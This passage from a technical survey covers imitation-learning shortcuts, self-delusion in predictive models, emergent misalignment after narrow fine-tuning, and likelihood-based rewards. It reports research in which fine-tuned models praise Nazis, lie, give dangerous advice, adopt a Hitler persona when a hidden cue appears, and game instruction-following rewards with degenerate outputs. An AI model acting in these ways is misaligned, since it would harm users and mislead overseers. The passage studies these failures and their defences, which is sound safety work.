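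Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict the speed from the camera image, which encourages it to learn visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but hardly changed in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

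Wen and colleagues tried to remove only the misleading part of the history. One network turns the observations into features, and an adversary predicts the previous action from those features and the current action. Training rewards features that predict the expert's current action but make the adversary inaccurate. Because the adversary also receives the current action, the features can keep whatever information the two actions share.

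The full method raised the walker's reward from 592 to 1,296 without any new expert queries. For a one-legged hopper, a version with only the adversary raised the reward from 293 to 683, even though its error in predicting held-out expert actions became about ten times larger. Choosing between the two hopper policies by prediction error would therefore have selected the one with the lower reward.

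This method does not work well on camera images. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) instead trained a separate network to predict the change in the expert's action from the image history. The policy combines this network's internal features with the current image, and the policy's training signal cannot alter those features. The network could still get a low loss by always predicting "no change", but its features would then contain little information about the previous action, so the policy could not use them to copy it.

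The table shows the average number of successful drives out of 100 in the training town, with three training runs for each method.

| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Image history | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| History with adversarial features | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| History with past images randomly dropped | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| History with extra weight on changes of action | 74.4 | 41.9 |
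| History and DAgger, 150,000 queries | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| History with features that predict the change | 78.1 | 52.0 |

The policy that saw only the current image did worst, so the history was useful. To measure copying, Chuang and colleagues replaced a moving car's image history with copies of the current image, as if the car were standing still. The ordinary policy then stopped in 40.9% of the cases where it would otherwise have driven on, compared with 16.2% for the policy using their method.

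When they simply added the predicted change to the previous action, the car failed every drive. The theorem about residual heads may explain why. If the history reveals the previous action, predicting the change is the same problem as predicting the new action, so the shortcut returns.

### Testing which inputs matter

De Haan and colleagues search for the real causes of the expert's actions by experiment. With n input features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they train one policy to work with any of them. On each training example, they hide a random selection of features and include in the input which ones remain. They then run the policy with different selections and keep the one that earns the most reward. In a variant, they ask the expert about situations where the policy's actions differ most between selections.

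On two simple control tasks, this targeted intervention identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. The variant that queried an expert needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to reach similar rewards. On the video games, only the version that used rewards worked.

The method needs inputs that separate into causes and distractions, and its results got worse when the researchers mixed the features together. In later tests by Wen and colleagues, where misleading information was spread over many dimensions, the method scored below plain cloning with history on all four tasks where it could run.

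### How a guess becomes evidence

Self-delusion can occur even when a model predicts its data perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records do not include what the expert knew.

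The best model gives each box a probability of one half, then predicts a prize with certainty once the expert has opened one. Its loss is 0.693 nats for the choice and zero for the contents, the lowest possible. When the model chooses a box itself, it picks one at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time it finds the frog.

The error lies in how the model updates its estimate of the prize's location, θ. When the expert takes action a, Bayes' rule gives

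P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

The factor P(a | θ) is appropriate here because the expert's choice depended on θ. The model's own choice did not, so this factor should drop out. In the notation of causal inference, do(a) marks an action that someone sets from outside, an intervention:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

P(prize | do(a)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

An agent can learn from the result of its own action but not from having chosen it. A model that conditions on its own action as if the expert had taken it treats a random choice as evidence of what the expert knew.

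The error can persist even when the model observes results. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Before playing, the model assigns each machine a 20% chance of being the best. The next table shows the probability that machine 3 is the best, according to the model, after the model has played it once.

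| Result | Own action counted as evidence | Own action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No payout | 33% | 8% |
| Payout | 82% | 43% |

If the model conditions on its own action, it assigns a higher probability to a machine being the best even after that machine fails to pay, because choosing the machine multiplies the odds by 6 and the failure only divides them by 3. In three illustrative runs of 20 plays, the model that conditioned on its own actions settled on the wrong machine twice. In one run, it played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. The model that treated its actions as interventions tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three runs.

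The same can happen in text. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a language model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who wrote the paper, so the model then predicts text as if Maxwell did write it, repeating and building on the mistake. The effect is small when the context already reveals the hidden fact.

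Larger models and more demonstrations do not fix this, because the model already predicts the demonstrations perfectly. The guardrails that hide inputs do not help either. In the prize game, every record ends with a prize, so even a model that is not shown which box the expert opened would predict a prize with certainty.

### Teaching with the expert's hypothetical action

Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure, counterfactual teaching, that removes self-delusion. At each step, the model predicts the expert's action and samples its own from that prediction. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what the right action would have been, and the loss is minus the log of the probability the model gave that action. The model's own action stays in the history, and the world responds to it.

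The model learns to predict the box's contents from what it finds there. When it makes its own choices, it finds a prize half the time, so the best prediction becomes one half. Its guesses no longer predict the hidden fact, so the model learns to ignore them.

The procedure closely resembles DAgger because in both, the expert labels situations that the learner has reached. DAgger can therefore also correct self-delusion if its expert knows the hidden fact and the learner's own actions remain in the history. DAgger becomes less useful against copying as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but correcting self-delusion still requires the expert's answers, however well the learner predicts them.

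Recorded demonstrations cannot replace such an expert. If the expert in the recording opens box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A different recording that begins with box 2 does not help, because the prize may have been somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues treat learning only from demonstrations as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew.

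### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues show that the model does not need the expert if it trains on the results of its own actions. They tested this with a padlock that opens when 15 switches match a secret code. Ten switches always have the same correct setting, and the other five vary at random. The experts in the data knew the whole code, so a small transformer learned that the lock opens after the last expected switch.

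The researchers then trained the model further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. Their measure of delusion, the KL divergence between the true and predicted chances that the lock had opened, fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the model had learned to detect its failures but still could not predict the five random settings. A model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time, so the expert data was useful.

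They also describe a related fault, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses as if a less competent player will make its later moves. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always score 1, a heart in the first round scores 1 half the time, and anything else scores 0. A model learns from random players, and its users then ask it for a winning player's moves.

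Among random players, one quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. The model therefore starts with a diamond only one third of the time. This correctly predicts how often past winners started with a diamond, but it is a bad choice because the model would always follow a first diamond with two more.

Each time the model is retrained on its own winning games, its odds of starting with a diamond double. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and the average payoff rises from 0.67 to 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining approaches an optimal policy if the original players made every possible move at least some of the time. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when it moved first from 0.71 to 0.83. Their measure of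 incoherence did not fall consistently, which is compatible with the proof because it applies only in the limit.

Both experiments depended on real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that if developers simply add a model's own text to its training data, the model will only confirm its delusions. Unfiltered retraining would be just as bad for a policy that copies its last action, because in a record of its own driving, the previous action always predicts the next one.

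## When a broad change of character lowers the loss more easily than a narrow one

Developers often fine-tune a language model on a few thousand examples of one task. Many internal changes can fit those examples equally well. The loss is not computed on other prompts, so the model's behaviour on them depends on which change the optimiser reaches most easily. This may not be the change the developers wanted, as with the shortcuts that imitators learn. If the examples contain subtly harmful answers, the easiest change may be to make the model more harmful in general.

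### Two changes with the same loss

Suppose the log-odds that a model gives a harmful answer are

−4 + b + ck

Here k measures how closely the prompt resembles the fine-tuning task. It is 0.5 for the fine-tuning prompts and 0 for unrelated questions. Both b and c start at zero. Training can raise b, which affects every prompt, or c, which affects only prompts that resemble the task.

If all the fine-tuning answers are harmful, the loss depends only on b + 0.5c. Every combination of b and c that brings this sum to 8 gives the same loss, 0.018 nats per answer.

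| Change | b | c | Size, √(b² + c²) | Harmful answers on the task | Harmful answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Purely narrow | 0 | 16 | 16 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Purely broad | 8 | 0 | 8 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Gradient descent | 6.4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 98.2% | 91.7% |

The gradient on c is always half the gradient on b, so gradient descent makes a mostly broad change, which is also the smallest change that reaches that loss. If the model had a stronger internal signal for the task, with k = 2 on the fine-tuning prompts, gradient descent would reach the same loss at b = 1.6 and c = 3.2, and only 8.3% of answers elsewhere would be harmful.

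### The insecure code experiment

Betley and colleagues reported a real case in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the training set had 6,000 examples, and the researchers had removed comments and variable names that hinted at security.

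The misaligned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but the researchers had picked these questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the prompts resembled the coding task, the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

Two control models did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. One was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a security class, so the model can predict these answers without becoming more malicious.

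However, the second control still produced some misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and presented the unrelated questions as material for a class. The model then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while a model trained on secure code gave almost none. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time in the same test.

Fine-tuning data don't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused it, while training on popular tastes did not.

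### Is the broad change really easier?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. They obtained a narrowly misaligned model by adding a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, general misalignment was more stable and required a parameter change with a smaller norm. After a little more training without the penalty, the narrow misalignment became general.

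The example above has the same tendency, since any gradient remaining at the purely narrow solution still raises b twice as fast as c. But a real model has billions of parameters rather than two, and the norm of a parameter change is only a rough measure of how easily an optimiser can reach it.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* varied the optimiser's path by trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data. None produced both a similar or lower training loss and better broad alignment. This is consistent with the broad change being the easier way to lower the loss, although other models or data might behave differently.

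### Characters, erosion and similarity

One explanation for the broad change is that models have already learned to imitate harmful characters from their pretraining text. Fine-tuning can then make the harmful answers more likely by making the assistant resemble one of these characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in a model. The training documents that activated it most strongly contained quotations from morally questionable characters, and artificially activating it steered the original model towards misalignment.

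*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) tested similar features in four open models. Activating single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and suppressing them in misaligned models nearly restored normal behavior. A search of a million web documents for the sources of these features found stories about villains and domination. The interventions show that these features can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning always works through the same ones.

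*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a second explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken that training a little. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of that alignment. But erosion alone does not explain why the same insecure code had so much less effect when users asked for it.

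Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that similarity to the fine-tuning data explains the result better than a general evil persona. They recorded the original model's activations (its internal states) on 822 prompts and measured how far each prompt was from the average fine-tuning prompt. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts received more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the original models. When the researchers simply instructed models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08, though it varied a lot between models.

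Training on the same content as code rather than advice produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Li and colleagues also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different versions of one model. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the one for insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

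These results are compatible with a change that spreads well beyond the task but fades with distance from it, and they are strong evidence against a single evil switch that every data set turns on. In the example above, gradient descent raises both b and c, so harmful answers also become more common as prompts get closer to the task. The measurements are fairly noisy because the automated judge's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60).

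### Replications

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a version trained on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, and Qwen3-235B were more misaligned than their secure-code versions in both training runs. Three more models showed the effect in one of two runs. The correlation between model size and severity was 0.67, driven by the models with more than 200 billion parameters.

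Small models can become misaligned when trained on other data, such as reckless medical advice, which misaligned all 12 models in the same study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen data sets, found large differences in susceptibility but no clear relationship with size. The fine-tuned models also became less coherent, so a measured change of character may partly be a general loss of quality.

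*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found it sensitive to minor details of the data. Differences in response length were the main reason a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

### Stopping before the broad change

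A developer can also stop training before the broad change becomes large. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during 40 steps of training on insecure code and looked for the last one without a statistically significant loss of alignment. In the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned 93% of the task on average by that checkpoint. For example, a developer could stop training DeepSeek-V3.1 after eight steps, when it had learned at least 93% of the task in both runs.

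For GPT-4o, whose checkpoints were not available, reducing the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and retained 97.7% of the task performance.

Their results do not necessarily contradict the test of 29 schedules. A model can already write insecure code reliably while its loss is still falling, because further training raises the probability it assigns to that code. The broad change could be an easy way to gain this last bit of likelihood.

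Early stopping failed on the medical data. The models became broadly misaligned after learning 38.6% of the task on average, and none could retain 90% of the task without this misalignment. Giving reckless medical advice is close to the harmful behaviour that the alignment test measures, so the narrow change may differ little from the broad one.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and omits that instruction when the model is in use. If the instruction makes the recorded answer likely, the model has less to learn. In the example above, the gradient on b starts at −0.982. An instruction that raises the log-odds of a harmful answer by 6 during training reduces the gradient's starting magnitude to 0.119. Gradient descent can then reach the same loss with b = 1.6 instead of 6.4.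 With b = 1.6 and no instruction, 8.3% of answers to unrelated questions are harmful.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already made Spanish likely during training, so lowering the loss did not require a general habit of answering in Spanish.

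They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three data sets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. Misalignment fell sharply in all three, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour without the instruction. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention bad behaviour had no such effect. The educational control may work for the same reason, since its users explicitly ask for the insecure code.

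In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method against cheating on coding tests, reliance on misleading correlations, flattery and toxic replies. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In one experiment, a small model learned only from solutions written to pass a visible test. With two of the four inoculation instructions, it wrote correct programs more often than before training.

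The method depends heavily on the instruction's wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Developers must also know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to obey later requests for the unwanted behaviour. Safety-trained models may refuse the instruction, and it then removes little of the gradient. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to draw out the unwanted behaviour and suggests refusals as a possible reason. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

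### Steering the model's activations during training

Preventive steering does the same thing inside the network. Engineers first record the model's activations while it follows an instruction to be evil and while it follows one to be helpful. The average difference between them is a persona vector e. During fine-tuning, they add a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αe

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. The engineers remove the vector after training. Unlike an instruction, the vector doesn't depend on whether the model will play an evil character during fine-tuning, although extracting it requires some examples of the model playing one.

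### Ordinary data and penalties on change

Mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data makes the loss also depend on prompts outside the task. In the example above, ordinary answers to unrelated questions push b back down but do not affect c, so the optimiser has to make a narrower change.

Kaczér and colleagues select the ordinary examples that are most useful for this. They compute each answer's loss under the aligned model and under several deliberately misaligned ones, and choose examples with a high score

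s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where ε is a small positive constant. These are answers that a misaligned model would find unlikely, so making the model more harmful raises their loss. The researchers also exclude refusals, because training on many of them led to incoherent answers to ordinary questions.

A KL penalty, which developers also use when they optimise a model for reward, adds to the loss a multiple of the KL divergence between the new model and the original. If developers calculate it on unrelated prompts, its gradient opposes the broad change but not the narrow one. Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the fine-tuning examples, so it opposed both changes.

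The tests of these methods used a 7-billion-parameter model and four data sets, one of bad code and one each of bad legal, medical and security advice. The table shows averages over the four data sets, calculated from the paper's results. There was one training run per data set, and the two mixing methods used 5% extra data.

| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the narrow task | Incoherent answers to general questions |
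|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Random ordinary data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |

The third column measures whether the model still learned its task. Selected data did best overall because it removed most of the broad misalignment without preventing the narrow behaviour. Inoculation was weak on this model but worked much better on one with 32 billion parameters.

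The side effects also appeared on harmless tasks. In algebra problems with redefined operators, the KL penalty kept accuracy at 1% or less, compared with 30–38% for ordinary fine-tuning. But it did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but accuracy stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. Neither inoculation nor mixing in ordinary data reduced the gains.

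### Misalignment that only appears with a cue

A narrower change can still affect contexts that only partly resemble the task. If ordinary data bring b back to zero in the example above, c must rise to 16. A question with k = 0.25 then gets a harmful answer half the time.

Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o after mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions, which had nothing to do with programming, were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

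Training on ordinary conversations afterwards was more effective. After 10,000 examples, the coding prompt produced misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, compared with about 0.1% or less on the standard test. Part of the disagreement over mixed data may come from differences between the tests, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test prompts substantially changed the measured rates.

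An inoculation instruction can become a cue for the behavior it was meant to suppress. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small number of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, the models almost never identified themselves as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. When the instruction was present, they did so nearly every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it triggered the behavior, so the size of this risk is hard to predict.

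The risk was lower when models learned from their own answers. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When the researchers then gave it the same instruction with unrelated questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the other model's reasoning in the training data lowered the rate to 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run on answers generated without reasoning.

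These conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, where inoculation has had its most practical test. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. Anthropic then began using inoculation to train its Claude models. The study also shows that chat tests can miss misalignment. In models trained without inoculation, later safety training on chat prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

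## Objectives computed from the model's own likelihoods

When developers fine-tune a model on fixed examples, the model can lower its loss only by predicting those examples better. Some later training stages also compute a score from likelihoods, but there the model may write the text before a recorded answer, or the whole response. In others, the model only has to make one answer more likely relative to another. In all these cases, the score can improve without the behaviour developers wanted.

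### Rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer likely

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works best on problems whose answers a program can check. No simple program can check a long proof or an essay, but a data set often contains a reference answer a* for each prompt p. Developers can then reward a chain of thought z by the log-probability that the model π gives to the reference answer after it:

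R(z) = log π(a* | p, z)

The average reward is J = Σ π(z | p) log π(a* | p, z), summed over all possible chains of thought. Since π appears twice in each product, the gradient has two terms:

∇J = E[log π(a* | p, z) ∇log π(z | p) + ∇log π(a* | p, z)]

The term with ∇log π(z | p) applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning. In practice, developers take each chain of thought's reward and subtract the average reward of the other chains sampled for the same prompt. If the reference proof has a log-probability of −200 after a short chain and −210 after a long one, the update makes the short chain more likely and the long one less likely, whatever they contain.

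The other term, ∇log π(a* | p, z), is ordinary log-likelihood training on the reference answer, with the reasoning in the context. It can raise the reward even if the reasoning contributes nothing.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with several others. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. The lengths include about five formatting tokens.

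| Training | Short maths answers: correct under greedy decoding | Short maths answers: tokens of reasoning | Long proofs: tokens of reasoning | Long proofs: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 327 | 474 | 3.62 |
| Log-probability reward | 43.3% | 299 | 9 | 3.04 |
| Probability reward | 44.2% | 314 | 470 | 3.62 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7% | 321 | not tested | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning | 14.4% | 5 | 5 | 3.04 |

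On long proofs, the model's reasoning almost disappeared, and it predicted the reference proofs exactly as well as a model trained without reasoning. A Qwen model of the same size went from 226 tokens of reasoning to 5. On short maths answers, the reasoning shortened early in training but then recovered, and the success rate more than doubled.

Using the probability itself as the reward avoided the collapse on proofs, but the model learned nothing. At the original model's average loss of 1.29 nats per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹², so every chain of thought gets a reward of practically zero.

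On short answers, training with the log-probability reward gave a lower success rate than training with the right-or-wrong reward (34.7% versus 41.4%) when the researchers sampled answers instead of decoding greedily. The log-probability reward penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the model keeps some probability on every plausible answer, and sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

### Why the reasoning disappeared

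Kwiatkowski and colleagues partly explain why training shortens the chains of thought. They sampled 1,000 chains from the original model for each of 100 problems. Within a problem, the reference answer tended to be more likely after a shorter chain. On the proofs, this correlation vanished when they pooled all the problems, but training still favoured shorter chains because it compares chains only within a problem. The original model also gave the reference proof a higher probability directly after the question than after its own reasoning.

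The logarithm can make useful reasoning lower the reward. Suppose that after reasoning, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and one in a million otherwise. Its average reward is −1.39. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 without reasoning, its reward is −1.20. The reward therefore favours skipping the reasoning, although the success rate would fall from 89% to 30%.

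Log-likelihood training on the answers gradually removes this penalty by making the model less confident after its reasoning. This might help explain why reasoning on short answers shrank and then recovered, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

Two direct fixes preserved the reasoning but left the reference answers less likely than they were with no fix. One was a stronger KL penalty. The other was a fixed penalty for each token by which the reasoning fell short of a threshold of 100 to 500 tokens.

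They also tried a warm start, first training the model to predict reference answers after its own chains of thought, without changing how it wrote those chains. The chains then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity still only matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. More training might change this. They cite a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues in which a related reward beat ordinary fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training.

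Dropping the reasoning may be the right response to this reward. If the reasoning doesn't make the reference proof more likely, it only adds computation, and the model did become better at predicting the proofs. But the likelihood of one reference proof is a poor measure of whether a model can prove the theorem, because reasoning that led to a different valid proof could lower the reward. The study used only likelihood to evaluate long answers, so it doesn't show whether the lost reasoning would have helped the model write better proofs.

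### Rewarding individual steps of reasoning

*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan et al., 2026) uses a similar reward for creative writing but adds several guardrails. It splits the reasoning into steps and measures the log-probability of a reference text after each one. A step earns credit only if it contains a reflective phrase such as "wait" or "but" and raises that log-probability. The size of the increase does not matter, so a single large jump cannot dominate the reward.

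The reward for n such steps is tanh(n/τ), which levels off as n grows, so the model eventually gains little by adding more. If τ is 3, the reward is 0.76 for three steps, 0.96 for six and 0.995 for nine. A second part of the reward ranks each complete output against others for the same prompt by how likely it makes the reference text. Ranking removes the effect of some prompts having much less predictable references than others.

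An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had already been trained on examples of such reasoning. Further training with the combined reward raised its score on one long-form writing test from 42.0 to 49.8, and its scores on three other writing tests by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Without the credit for reflective steps, the long-form score was 41.6. Language models graded the tests, so the gains may partly reflect the graders' biases.

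This design encourages the model to keep reasoning, but the model could exploit it by making mistakes and correcting them. A step that makes the reference less likely is not penalized in the step count, while a "wait" that reverses the drop is rewarded. The levelling-off limits this gain, and the ranking does not reward reasoning that leaves the reference only as likely as it was at the start.

The log-probability reward needs fewer guardrails when answers are short. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) found that this reward and a right-or-wrong reward both gave an average accuracy of 31.5% on mathematics and science, while the log-probability reward did better on general knowledge (36.4% against 34.6%).

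### Rewarding a response for being likely

Developers can also reward a model for writing responses that are themselves likely. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried this as a remedy for reward hacking in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Some training tasks combine a request with a constraint that a program can check, such as a limit on repeated words. If the reward depends only on the constraint, a model can earn it without answering the request. One model trained with such a reward was asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, and it replied only "config".

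Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. Bayes' rule gives

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The program checks whether the response meets the constraints, which corresponds to log p(c | x, y). Its reward leaves out log p(y | x), which measures how natural the response would be as an answer to the request alone. The researchers estimated this missing term with a frozen copy of the original model, π_ref, as the average log-likelihood per token:

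ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

They then added a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ) to the reward of any response that met at least one constraint. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, as intended. But response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%.

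This is likelihood inflation, which happens because repeated text is very easy to predict. Suppose a sensible 100-token answer has an average log-likelihood of −1.5. If the model adds 900 tokens of repetition with an average of −0.05, the average for the whole response rises to −0.195, and the bonus grows from 0.022 to 0.082.

Using the total log-likelihood would remove this incentive, since the total falls from −150 to −195. But it would favour very short responses, for the same reason that the most probable translation was often empty. Bayes' rule does not prevent either problem, because maximising p(y | x, c) means searching for the mode.

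### Paying the bonus only within a band

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, CALIF, rewards responses for having a normal likelihood instead of a high one. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen copy scores both as answers to the request alone, which gives a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

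- Below ℓ₀, the response gets only the program's reward for meeting the constraints.
- Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it gets that reward plus a fixed bonus of 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it gets nothing.

Suppose the bounds are −1.6 and −0.9. A response that meets every constraint gets a reward of 1.1 if it falls between the bounds and 1.0 if it falls below them. The padded response from the example above, at −0.195, is above the upper bound and gets zero, so its repetition is no longer rewarded.

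These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Average log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
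| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Both bounds were necessary. Without the lower bound, the model went back to very short responses that met the constraints but had little content. Its responses became longer, more predictable and lower in quality without the upper bound.

CALIF kept quality at about its original level but improved constraint following less than training on constraints alone did. Across five model configurations, training on constraints alone raised the share of constraints met from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96, while CALIF reached 34.6% and 4.59. CALIF also improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three broader tests of instruction following, compared with 14 for training on constraints alone.

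Strengthening the KL penalty enough to preserve the small model's quality was a worse compromise, because the share of constraints met then rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. Basing the bonus on a stronger language model's quality ratings produced higher quality than CALIF in the two models tested, but fewer responses met the constraints, and the extra model had to run during training.

The band is a rough filter. A response whose average falls inside it isn't necessarily ordinary, because a model could combine very predictable passages with very improbable ones. In addition, the upper bound comes from a single random response. Another response drawn in the same way would have an even chance of exceeding it, so CALIF sometimes gives no reward to a good answer. Bands based on eight responses of each kind gave similar results, which suggests that this randomness did little harm on average.

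### A loss that depends only on a difference

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which left one model badly miscalibrated in the calibration tests described earlier, uses pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one (y⁺) to the other (y⁻). The loss is

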